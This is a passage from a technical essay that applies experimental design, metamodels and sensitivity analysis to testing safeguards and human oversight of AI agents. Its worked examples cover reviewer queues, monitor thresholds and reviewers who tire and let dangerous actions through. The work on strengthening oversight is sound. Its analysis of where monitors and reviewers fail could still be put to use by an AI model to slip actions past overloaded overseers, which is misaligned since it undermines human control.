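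### How many settings it takes to trigger a failure

Covering all pairs is useful only if pairs cause most failures. NIST researchers have collected evidence on this from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) cite a study of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, of which 109 had enough information to analyse. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the reported flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger.

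In other software, testing all pairs can miss more failures. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) studied, a single value caused about 40 per cent of failures and two values together caused another 30 per cent. Testing all pairs would therefore guarantee finding only about 70 per cent of the failures, while testing all triples would raise that to almost 90 per cent. NIST's *Our Research Program* states that all or nearly all failures across thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer.

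Higher strengths need more configurations, but the number can still be manageable. Hiess and Kampel prove that 18 configurations are the fewest that cover every combination of settings for any three of 20 on-off switches.

These failures come from conventional software, and nobody has made a similar count for safeguards around agents. Given the three-way interactions in *DefenseComposer*, testing only pairs may miss more failures in agent safeguards than it did in the medical devices. Failure reports also include only the faults that someone noticed and traced, which probably favours simple ones.

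### Why one pass is not enough for an agent

The guarantee of a covering array holds only if a faulty combination fails every time it runs, but an agent may fail only on some attempts or some tasks. If a faulty pair causes a failure in 5 per cent of runs, the chance of missing it in r independent runs is 0.95ʳ, so the experimenter needs 59 runs of that pair to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the pair causes a failure in only 1 per cent of runs, the experimenter needs 299.

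Other safeguards can also hide the fault. In the six-configuration array, 15 of the 45 pairs of safeguards are on together only in configuration 1, where all ten are on. With that many safeguards on, an agent might stop before it reaches the step where the fault appears. Hiess and Kampel's definition allows arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times. If those appearances are in different configurations, the fault has several chances to show up alongside different safeguards, whereas repeating configuration 1 would keep the same safeguards on each time.

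Agents fail some tasks even without safeguards, so one failed task in a covering array is weak evidence that any combination of settings caused the failure. Covering arrays work best for faults with a clear and repeatable symptom, such as a crash, a rejected tool call or an altered file identifier. An operator can check for these with scripted tool calls instead of a live agent, which removes most of the randomness and makes it easy to repeat the whole array after every change to the harness.

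## Metamodels for thresholds, reviewer load and simulated oversight

D-optimal designs and covering arrays are built from levels that the experimenter has already fixed. For a continuous setting, such as a monitor's threshold, testing two levels shows which gives the higher response, but not how the response varies between them. A metamodel estimates the response at untested values from a limited number of tested ones.

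### The reviewer's queue

Deferral is a useful example because we can calculate the whole curve. A lower threshold makes the monitor flag more actions, and each flagged action joins a queue for a human reviewer. Suppose escalations arrive at random, a per hour on average, and one reviewer can complete m per hour. If the gaps between escalations and the review times both follow exponential distributions, and a is smaller than m, the average time from escalation to answer is

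1/(m − a) hours

A reviewer who handles 30 reviews an hour spends an average of two minutes on each. If 20 escalations arrive per hour, each is answered after an average of 6 minutes, including time in the queue. If 28 arrive per hour, the average rises to 30 minutes. A 40 per cent increase in load makes the delay five times as long because a reviewer with little spare time takes very long to clear each random burst of escalations.

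If a second reviewer of the same speed shares the queue, the average time becomes 4m/(4m² − a²).

| | 20 escalations an hour | 28 escalations an hour | Effect of the lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 6.0 minutes | 30.0 minutes | +24.0 minutes |
| Two reviewers | 2.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | +0.3 minutes |

Threshold and staffing therefore interact strongly (−11.8 minutes by Yates's formula). The interaction remains on a log scale, since lowering the threshold multiplies the delay by 5 with one reviewer and by 1.14 with two. An experimenter who tested thresholds only with two reviewers on duty would conclude that the threshold hardly affects delay, which would be badly wrong for a night shift with one reviewer.

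Averages also understate the problem when an answer has a deadline. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, ties the time allowed for a human response to the action's reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo it. With one reviewer, the share of answers that take longer than t hours is e^−(m − a)t. With a 15-minute window, 8 per cent of answers come too late at 20 escalations an hour and 61 per cent at 28.

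The threshold can vary. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a team of reviewers with random arrivals and prove that, in their model, the best threshold rises as the backlog grows and falls as the automated system becomes less reliable. They also show that beyond a certain combination of load and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. For an operator who uses such a rule, the numerical factor to test is how much the threshold rises with each waiting case, instead of the threshold itself.

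### Straight lines and quadratics

At 24 escalations an hour, one reviewer takes 10 minutes on average. A straight line through the results at 20 and 28 escalations an hour would predict 18 minutes. Testing the middle value shows the curvature, and three values are enough to fit a quadratic.

A response surface is the response as a function of the numerical settings, and the quadratic is its traditional model. For two settings, x₁ and x₂, it is

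y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂² + error

A quadratic metamodel adds squared terms to the regression for a two-factor factorial, so it can fit one peak or valley in each setting. With k settings, the model has 1 + 2k + k(k − 1)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two settings and 28 for six. Ordinary regression estimates all the coefficients.

For the queue, coding 20, 24 and 28 escalations as −1, 0 and +1 gives a delay of 10 + 12x + 8x² minutes.

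| Escalations an hour | True delay | Straight line | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 21 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| 26 | 15.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| 28 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 29 | 60.0 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The quadratic fits much better than the line from 20 to 28 escalations, but it predicts that the delay falls as escalations rise from 20 to 21, which can't happen. Just outside the tested range, it underestimates the delay by more than a third. *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization* (Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2025) describes linear and quadratic models as simple and needing little computation, but often not flexible enough for systems with strong curvature.

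Changing the scale sometimes removes the difficulty. With one reviewer, the reciprocal of the delay is m − a, which is exactly linear, so two levels would be enough. But experimenters rarely know the right transformation in advance, and in this example the reciprocal is no longer linear once a second reviewer is added.

### Spreading out the configurations

A more flexible metamodel needs configurations spread across the whole range of each setting, not just at its ends and middle. The most common way to choose them is a Latin hypercube. To choose n configurations, the experimenter divides each setting's range into n equal intervals and lists those intervals in random order. The first configuration uses the first interval in each list, the second uses the second, and so on. The value within each interval can be random or the midpoint.

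Here is a Latin hypercube of five configurations, using midpoints, for a monitor's threshold and the longest time that a tool call may wait for a reviewer before the harness refuses it:

| Configuration | Threshold (0 to 100) | Longest wait (0 to 60 minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 | 90 | 42 |

A Latin hypercube with five configurations tests five different values of each setting, whereas a 3 × 3 grid needs nine configurations to test three values of each. If the waiting limit does not matter, the grid gives results at only three threshold values, while a Latin hypercube with nine configurations would give results at nine.

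The random orders can also turn out badly. With two settings and five configurations, 2 of the 120 possible pairings form a perfect diagonal, in which both settings rise together or one rises as the other falls. The data then can't separate their effects, as with aliasing in a fractional factorial. *Chapter 4 Space-filling Design*, from an online textbook on metamodels, describes an alternative, the maximin design, which makes the smallest distance between any two configurations as large as possible. A simple compromise is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose two closest configurations are farthest apart. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025), a review of these designs, also covers the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any point in the range to its nearest tested configuration, and relates it to the accuracy of the metamodel described next.

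### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, or kriging model, doesn't assume a particular shape such as a quadratic. It assumes that configurations with similar settings have similar responses, and that the similarity fades with distance. The response is an overall mean β₀ plus a random surface whose values at two configurations, a distance d apart, have covariance

k(d) = σ² exp(−d²/2l²)

Here σ is how far the surface typically departs from the mean, and the length-scale l controls how quickly correlation falls with distance. The surface's values at two configurations have a correlation of 0.61 when the configurations are one length-scale apart and about 0.01 when they are three apart. Software usually estimates σ and l from the data. Other covariance formulas suit rougher surfaces.

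Given measured responses f, the prediction at an untested configuration x is

β₀ + k′K⁻¹(f − β₀)

where K holds the covariances among the tested configurations and k holds their covariances with x. In effect, the prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of the measured departures from it, and nearby configurations usually get the most weight. The model also gives a standard error for each prediction, which is zero at a tested configuration and grows with distance from the data. Cano and colleagues chose Gaussian processes for their air traffic simulators partly because of this built-in uncertainty, and partly because they need much less training data than deep neural networks.

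### Separating run noise from uncertainty about the surface

The basic Gaussian process treats every measurement as exact and passes through all of them. That suits a simulator that always returns the same answer for the same inputs. An agent's unsafe-outcome rate, measured over a limited number of runs, is not exact. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, extended the model to noisy simulations. Their method adds the variance of each configuration's average to the diagonal of K, so the prediction becomes

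β₀ + k′(K + N)⁻¹(ȳ − β₀)

where ȳ holds the measured averages and N is the matrix of their noise variances.

We can do the calculation by hand when there is only one tested configuration. Suppose unsafe-outcome rates have a mean of 20 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, both known, and the tested configuration had a rate of 40 per cent. The noise variance of that rate is 0.4 × 0.6 divided by the number of runs.

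| Runs at the tested configuration | Predicted rate there | Standard error there | Standard error one length-scale away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 30.2% | 7.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 1,500 | 39.7% | 1.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Unlimited | 40.0% | 0 | 8.0 points |

With 25 runs, the model's prediction moves only halfway toward the surprising result, and the other half is attributed to luck. Increasing the runs to 1,500 moves the prediction nearly all the way. The extra 1,475 runs barely help one length-scale away, because the remaining uncertainty there is about the surface, and only a test nearer to that point can reduce it. Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse describe this trade-off between repeating old configurations and trying new ones.

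N is diagonal only if the noise at one configuration is uncorrelated with the noise at another. Giving every configuration the same tasks makes the noise correlated, because an unusually hard set of tasks raises all the rates together. The experimenter can enter the covariances in N, or model each configuration's difference from a baseline.

Rare outcomes cause a worse problem. According to *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity*, from the same online textbook, Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least 10 repeats per configuration to estimate the noise. If the true unsafe-outcome rate is 2 per cent, ten runs have an 82 per cent chance of containing no unsafe outcome at all. The estimated noise is then zero, so the model treats the observed rate of zero as exact. The textbook's preferred method, a later one by Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, fits a second Gaussian process to the noise. Nearby configurations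 then share information about the noise, so no minimum number of repeats is needed.

Their method also groups repeated runs to save computing time. In the textbook's example of 100 distinct inputs, each repeated 1 to 50 times, grouping cut the fitting time from 163 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

### Yes-or-no responses and on/off safeguards

Even with good noise estimates, a standard Gaussian process can predict an unsafe-outcome rate below zero. Sung, Hung and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Gaussian Process Model for Computer Experiments with Binary Time Series*, avoid this by modelling the log-odds:

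log-odds of p(x) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α_k x_k + Z(x)

Each run is a yes-or-no draw with probability p(x), and Z is a Gaussian process that models the variation that the linear terms leave out. Predictions always lie between 0 and 1, and ten safe runs are no longer treated as proof of perfect safety. Fitting takes more work because the likelihood has no simple formula, so Sung and colleagues use an approximation.

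The model was developed for simulated experiments on cells that sometimes stick together on contact. Earlier contacts affect later ones, so the model includes terms for previous outcomes and for how those outcomes interact with the settings. In a model of a human reviewer, the same terms could show whether approving one request makes approval of the next more likely, and whether that tendency is stronger when the monitor escalates more.

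On/off safeguards raise a different difficulty, since "on" and "off" have no distance between them. Deng and Wu (2026), in *A General Framework For Modeling Gaussian Process with Qualitative and Quantitative Factors*, place each option of a categorical factor at a position in an artificial space and estimate the positions from the data. Options that give similar results end up close together. The covariance between two configurations is then

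σ² × (similarity of numerical settings) × (similarity of categorical settings)

For an on/off safeguard, the second part is one number, the correlation between the response surfaces with the safeguard on and off. If it is close to 1, runs with the safeguard off are highly informative about thresholds with it on. If it is zero, the metamodel has to learn the two surfaces separately. Some versions allow only positive correlations, which would be a poor choice for a safeguard that reverses the effect of a threshold.

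Multiplying the two parts assumes that the numerical settings matter about as much, and as smoothly, under every option. This is false for the queue, where the same change in escalations adds 24 minutes with one reviewer and 0.3 with two. Deng and Wu note that more general models are possible but think their complexity would limit the practical benefit. With only two staffing levels, it is easy to fit a separate metamodel for each. Configurations with no monitor also need separate treatment because they have no threshold. If every factor is on/off, there is nothing to interpolate, so the regression with product terms is enough.

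### Choosing where to test next

Experimenters can add configurations after running the first set. Cano and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps: fit the metamodel to the results so far, predict across the range, choose new configurations, and run them. The simplest rule for the third step is to choose the configuration whose prediction has the largest standard error. The cycle ends when the money runs out or when new results no longer improve the predictions.

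That rule suits an experimenter who wants to model the whole surface, for example to calculate sensitivity indices from the metamodel. Someone looking for the best configuration can use expected improvement, the average amount by which an untested configuration would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. It favours configurations whose predicted results are good or very uncertain. Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse know of no evidence that any one such rule is consistently best.

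Both rules can assign many runs to settings nobody would use, such as a threshold that flags every action. Cano and colleagues advise that, before starting, experimenters set a domain of applicability, the ranges within which the metamodel has to be accurate. They also warn that a metamodel can't cover every input of a complex simulator because the number of runs needed grows too fast with the number of inputs, so screening comes first.

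### Testing the metamodel on unseen configurations

A flexible metamodel can fit its own data perfectly and still predict badly, so the experimenter has to test it on configurations not used in the fit. The textbook's example fits the model to ten points of a single 20-point Latin hypercube and tests it on the other ten. Every run of a test configuration has to be left out of the fit. Otherwise the test would measure how repeatable the averages are rather than how well the metamodel predicts results between the fitted configurations.

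The usual measure of prediction error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result. Part of this error is noise in the test results. Suppose the held-out configurations have unsafe-outcome rates around 20 per cent, each measured in 100 independent runs, so that each measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the root-mean-square error is 5 points, the metamodel's own error is about √(5² − 4²) = 3 points. The stated uncertainty is also worth checking. About 95 per cent of the test results should fall within the 95 per cent prediction intervals, once these allow for run noise.

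When configurations are too expensive to run only for validation, leave-one-out cross-validation is a reasonable substitute for a held-out set. It refits the metamodel with each configuration left out in turn and compares the prediction for that configuration with its actual result. Deng and Wu use it to choose between covariance formulas.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Replaying saved runs works for comparing monitors, and it can also set a deferral threshold when people review only finished results. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to compare rules for accepting or escalating a result. It chooses the rule that meets a reliability target with the least human review on one set of cases, then tests that rule on others. In a test on clinical audits, two agents were right 72.8 and 72.5 per cent of the time without help. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent,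 they needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of cases, respectively.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) combines saved scores with a simulated reviewer. The dataset contains 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A guard (in effect, a monitor with a deferral rule) allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to the reviewer.

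If the reviewer never makes mistakes, more escalation can only make the system safer. Turan counted a wrongly allowed action from the "block" group as 50 times worse than a false alarm, and the cheapest policy was then to escalate almost everything. The simulated reviewer instead gets worse with practice. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

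C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer's accuracy is 100 per cent for the first 25 reviews, then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until the 65th, after which it stays at 20 per cent. Dangerous actions, which here include those needing approval, can now get through if the guard allows them or if the reviewer, once past capacity, approves them.

| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
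| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full escalation in all three cases, which a test of only the two extremes would miss. With C = 25, escalating nothing lets through 100 per cent of dangerous actions and escalating everything lets through 57 per cent, so the experimenter would choose to escalate everything, even though a setting between the two lets through only 42 per cent. Testing a third level near the middle of the range would at least show that the relationship is not linear, and further tests could then locate the peak.

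### What produces the peak

Tiredness alone isn't enough to create the peak. Because reliability never falls below 20 per cent, one more review at the end of the list always has some chance of catching a dangerous action. Extra escalations do harm only when they are mostly safe actions that use up the reviewer's best attention. We can see this by applying Turan's formula to 125 actions in random order, 83 of them dangerous, with C = 25:

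| | Let through with 83 escalations | Let through with 125 escalations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard that escalates exactly the dangerous actions | 37% | 52% |
| Guard that escalates at random | 58% | 52% |

Escalating everything makes the system less safe with a perfect guard but safer with a useless one. The best threshold therefore depends on how good the guard is, and an experiment that varies only the threshold can't show this.

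The same calculation suggests that the order of the actions matters. It gives 52 per cent for full escalation, whereas Turan reports 57, so the dangerous actions probably came later than average in the list. The list's length also matters, because the simulated reviewer never rests. With only 25 actions and C = 25, the reviewer would never tire, and escalating everything would be best. A rate of 64 per cent is therefore specific to this list and this guard.

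The labels are also uncertain. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers. The simulated reviewers agreed moderately, at 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74 per cent of actions.

Most importantly, a formula stands in for the human reviewer. Turan states that the peak follows from the assumed fatigue and calls for a study that fits the curve to data from real reviewers.

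### Real reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence about real people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

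The decline supports Turan's general idea, but the testers' catch rates were much lower. Turan's exhausted reviewer still catches 20 per cent, more than these testers caught when fresh. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5 per cent after that. In the random-order calculation with a perfect guard, 88 per cent of dangerous actions then get through with 83 escalations and 90 per cent with 125. The peak remains but hardly matters, and the operator would do better to improve the monitor or the way people review.

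These figures come from Anthropic's test of its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code than in a test environment. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness.

### Metamodel error and simulation error

Cano and colleagues define a metamodel as "a model of a model", and each of the two models has its own error:

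metamodel − reality = (metamodel − simulation) + (simulation − reality)

The quadratic metamodel for the reviewer's queue predicts 18 minutes at 26 escalations an hour, while the queueing formula gives 15. The 3-minute difference is metamodel error. Testing the metamodel on held-out configurations reveals this error, and simulating more configurations or using a more flexible metamodel can reduce it.

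The queueing formula can itself be wrong, because it assumes that escalations keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. A coding agent usually stops while it waits for an answer, so it can't escalate anything else. Suppose 28 agents each escalate once per hour of work on average and then wait. The standard formulas for this kind of queue give an average time of about 8 minutes, compared with 30 in the original model. A metamodel could reproduce the original simulation perfectly and still be 22 minutes out. Testing it on unseen configurations would not reveal the error, because those results would come from the same simulation.

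Checking the simulation requires data from the real system. An operator can compare predicted queue waiting times with logs from a period not used to build the simulation, at more than one level of load. It also helps to test each assumption separately, for example by checking whether escalations slow down as the queue grows. A match on the average alone is weak evidence, because two wrong assumptions can cancel out at one load but not at another.

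The operator needs to know how often reviewers catch dangerous actions after 5, 50 or 100 reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad outputs into the stream of approvals and recording how many the reviewers catch, along with the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each decision. If the planted cases are placed at random, their detection rate by position directly estimates the curve that Turan had to assume. The harness must ensure that an approved test action never runs, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the prompt.

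When real data differ from the simulation's output, the experimenter can correct the simulation or model the difference. *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models* (2018) takes the second approach, extending stochastic kriging to combine simulation results with real observations. An operator could run the simulated queue at many combinations of threshold and staffing, observe the real queue at a few, and estimate how the difference varies across combinations. Those few observations limit the estimate's accuracy, and the estimate is least reliable at loads the real reviewers have never faced.

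## Using sensitivity analysis to find the settings that matter

Two methods of sensitivity analysis help an operator decide which settings to choose carefully and which to leave at their defaults. Morris's method gives a rough ranking of the settings and needs no metamodel. Sobol indices give each setting's share of the variation in the output, but usually require a metamodel.

### Morris's elementary effects

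The statistician Max Morris proposed his method in 1991 for simulations with many inputs. It is built from elementary effects. An elementary effect is the change in the response when one factor moves and the others stay where they are, divided by the size of the move:

elementary effect of factor i = [y(x with xᵢ + Δ) − y(x)]/Δ

For an on/off safeguard, this is just the response with the safeguard on minus the response with it off.

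The experimenter collects these effects along random paths. Each path starts at a random configuration and changes one factor at a time, in random order, keeping each change. In the control-room grid of Lee and colleagues, a path could start in the steady plant with no guardrails and no advisor, where 26.4 per cent of sessions ended unsafely. Adding the advisor lowers the rate to 18.1 per cent, an effect of −8.3 points. Switching to the leak then raises it to 40.3 per cent (+22.2), and turning on the guardrails lowers it to 29.2 per cent (−11.1).

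A path through k factors uses k + 1 configurations and gives one effect for each factor, so r paths need r(k + 1) configurations. For example, ten paths through ten factors need 110 configurations.

The method then summarises each factor's effects by the mean of their absolute values and by their standard deviation, or spread. The control room has only four possible elementary effects per factor, so we can list them all, in percentage points:

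| Factor | Elementary effects | Mean | Mean absolute effect | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | −2.8, +22.2, +8.3, +27.8 | +13.9 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Guardrails | −5.6, −16.7, +5.6, −11.1 | −6.9 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Advisor | −8.3, −19.4, +16.7, 0.0 | −2.8 | 11.1 | 13.2 |

The plain mean, which is the main effect, ranks the advisor last, but the mean absolute effect ranks it ahead of the guardrails. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that using absolute values prevents effects with opposite signs from cancelling.

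A large spread means that the factor's effect depends on where the experimenter measures it. The effect may change with the factor's own starting value, which is curvature, or with the value of another factor, which is an interaction. The reviewer's queue has both. With one reviewer, going from 20 to 24 escalations an hour adds 4 minutes to the average delay, and going from 24 to 28 adds 20, so there is curvature. With a second reviewer, each step adds less than half a minute, so escalations also interact with the number of reviewers. Either would produce a large spread for escalations in Morris's method, and *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) points out that the method's statistics don't show which one caused it.

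*Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a spread larger than the mean absolute effect is a sign of interactions or strong non-monotonic behaviour. The advisor's spread is 1.2 times its mean absolute effect. Because the advisor is either on or off, its effect can't have curvature, so the large spread must come from interactions or noise.

Noise is a bigger problem for agents than for the simulators Morris had in mind. Each control-room effect compares two cells of 72 sessions, so it has a standard error of about 6.9 points. Even a factor that did nothing would show a mean absolute effect of about 5.5 points, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. The spread of its effects would be about as large. The guardrails' 9.7 is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than it appears.

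Morris's method also uses runs inefficiently. Each elementary effect compares only two configurations, so with ten on/off safeguards, the estimated average effect of a safeguard has 5.5 times the variance it would have in a balanced factorial with the same total number of runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) compared methods on a model of material strength with ten inputs. Morris's method identified the three most important inputs in 44 runs, while a definitive screening design identified the same three in 25 runs and also showed which of them interacted.

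I expect Morris's method to be most useful when the settings are numerical and the response is easy to measure precisely, as delay in a simulated queue is. If an experimenter uses it to drop settings, the serious mistake is dropping one that matters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that guards against this by measuring extra elementary effects for the settings that look least important.

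### Dividing up the variance

The mathematician Ilya Sobol's indices start from a question about chance. Suppose someone picks every setting at random, independently of the others. The response then varies from one configuration to the next, and its variance splits into a part for each factor, a part for each pair, and so on:

Var(y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

The first-order index Sᵢ is the part due to factor i alone, as a share of the whole. The total index Tᵢ adds every interaction that involves i:

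Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all factors except i)] / Var(y)

Sᵢ measures how much the average response moves when factor i changes, and Tᵢ is the share of variance that would remain if we knew every setting except i. The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the share due to interactions involving i. Each interaction counts toward the total index of every factor in it, so the total indices can add up to more than 1.

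The difference between a setting's first-order and total indices is easy to misread. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025) calculates these indices for the settings of a memory shared by AI agents. One setting, the extra weight given to past failures, has a first-order index of 0.67 and a total index of 0.98. The paper concludes that most of this setting's influence comes from interactions, but interactions account for only 0.31 of the 0.98. The paper also treats the remaining settings as unimportant because their first-order indices are low, but at least one of them must take part in the interactions that make up the 0.31.

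The usual way to estimate the indices starts with two independent random sets of N configurations. For each of the k factors, the experimenter makes another set that copies the first but takes that factor's settings from the second, which brings the total to N(k + 2) configurations. The estimate of a factor's total index is the average squared change in the response when only that factor is replaced, divided by twice the variance of the response.

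N has to be large. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, used N = 512 for ten parameters of a tumour simulation, which took 512 × 12 = 6,144 parameter samples. If each sample needed 1,500 agent runs, the total would be 9.2 million runs. A metamodel avoids most of these runs. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, a metamodel fitted to 1,000 runs gave indices that matched those from a direct method that used two million runs.

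Experimenters can also estimate first-order indices from runs they already have. They group the runs by the level of one setting, and the index is 1 minus the ratio of the average within-group variance to the total variance. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that this needs no extra runs however many inputs there are, but that total indices take far more data. Existing runs are therefore poorly suited to detecting the effect of a setting like the advisor, which acts mainly through interactions.

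### An exact formula for on/off safeguards

This sampling is unnecessary if the factors are all on/off and the experimenter has run the full factorial, because the indices can then be calculated directly from the factorial effects. The main step of the proof is a standard result that O'Donnell (2012) derives in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* for any function of on/off inputs.

Code each factor as −1 or +1, with both equally likely and all factors independent. The regression with every product term fits the cells exactly:

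y = β₀ + Σ β_u x_u

Here u runs over all non-empty sets of factors, and x_u is the product of their codes, so x_SA = x_S x_A. Each x_u is −1 or +1, so its square is 1, and its average is 0. The product of two different terms is another term of the same kind, because any shared code squares to 1. For example, x_A × x_SA = x_S. That product therefore also averages 0. When we square y − β₀ and take the average, every cross term vanishes and leaves

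Var(y) = Σ β_u²

Averaging over all factors except i leaves only β₀ + βᵢxᵢ, which has variance βᵢ². If we instead fix all factors except i, only the terms that contain i still vary, and their average variance is the sum of their squared coefficients. So

Sᵢ = βᵢ² / Σ β_u²

Tᵢ = (sum of β_u² over all sets u that contain i) / Σ β_u²

Effects are twice the coefficients, so the factor of 4 cancels and we can use squared effects instead.

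The formula also connects the two methods. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) writes the change from switching factor i as twice the sum of the terms that contain i, with xᵢ removed. Squaring and averaging gives

Tᵢ = (mean² + spread²) / (4 Var(y))

where the mean and spread are those of the factor's elementary effects over the whole grid. The mean supplies the first-order part and the spread supplies the interactions.

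### The advisor's indices

The seven squared effects in the control room add up to 439.8 squared percentage points. The advisor's main effect contributes 7.7, and its interactions contribute 123.5 (S×A), 48.2 (G×A) and 1.9 (S×G×A). The advisor's first-order index is therefore 7.7/439.8 = 0.02, and its total index, which includes the interactions, is 181.3/439.8 = 0.41.

The advisor therefore contributes to two fifths of the variation, which a screen on main effects would miss. The guardrails have a much larger first-order index but a smaller total index.

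Some of this variation is sampling noise. Each effect has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which adds about 11.8 squared points to the squared effect on average. Subtracting 11.8 from each of the seven squared effects removes 82 squared points, nearly a fifth of the total.

| Factor | First-order | Total | First-order, noise removed | Total, noise removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
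| Guardrails | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Advisor | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.38 |

A share of variance can't be negative, so the −0.01 only means that the advisor's main effect is smaller than noise alone would typically produce. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2021) reports that common sampling estimators also give negative values when the true index is near zero.

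The correction does not change the ranking. If pairs of sessions with the same attack strategy always ended the same way, the noise would be twice as large, and the total indices would fall to 0.32 for the advisor and 0.08 for the guardrails. The advisor's index of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.2 even if all sessions are independent. The S×A effect is better evidence that the advisor matters, because it is more than three standard errors from zero.

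The correction matters much more for the other model in the grid. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running the control room, the uncorrected total index of the advisor is 0.93. But the seven squared effects add up to only 80 squared points, less than the 113 or so that chance alone would produce. No effect in those eight cells stands out from noise, so the 0.93 is a large share of a variation that may not exist. For this reason, an index should always be reported with the total variance used to calculate it.

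### Ranges and weights

The indices above give the steady plant and the leak equal weight, because the experiment did. Real plants rarely leak. *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) sets out the same expansion for unequal weights, which works once each code is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a leak occurs in one session out of 20. Without the noise correction, the indices become:

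| Factor | First-order, equal weights | First-order, rare leak | Total, equal weights | Total, rare leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Guardrails | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Advisor | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The data are the same, but the advisor's first-order index is now the largest instead of the smallest. Because leaks are rare, the average mostly reflects the advisor's benefit in the steady plant, and little offsets it.

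The range of a factor matters as much as its weights. In *More Is Not Always Better*, main effects explain 91.6 per cent of the variance, which by the formula is the sum of the five components' first-order indices. Tool use alone has an index of 0.86, partly because the tool component includes the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it start with a severe handicap. Across the 16 combinations that include tool use, main effects explain only 37 per cent of the variance in the published scores. The rest is interaction or noise, which can't be separated with only one score per combination. The 37 per cent figure is the relevant one for someone who would never deploy an agent without tools.

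The indices also depend on the choice of response. The control room indices divide up the variation between cell rates. If the response is instead whether a single session ends safely, the settings explain only about 6 per cent of the variance and chance explains the rest, so the advisor's total index falls from 0.41 to about 0.025.

A low index for a setting also doesn't mean that the safeguard is unimportant. If the experiment varies a monitor's threshold only between 60 and 70, the threshold's index could be near zero even though the monitor stops most of the harm. Barbedienne and colleagues describe the same problem in simulators built from several models, where the sensitivity to a model's parameters doesn't measure how much the model itself contributes. Adding "no monitor" as a level would measure the monitor's contribution, but then the threshold and the monitor would no longer be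 independent.

### Settings that depend on one another

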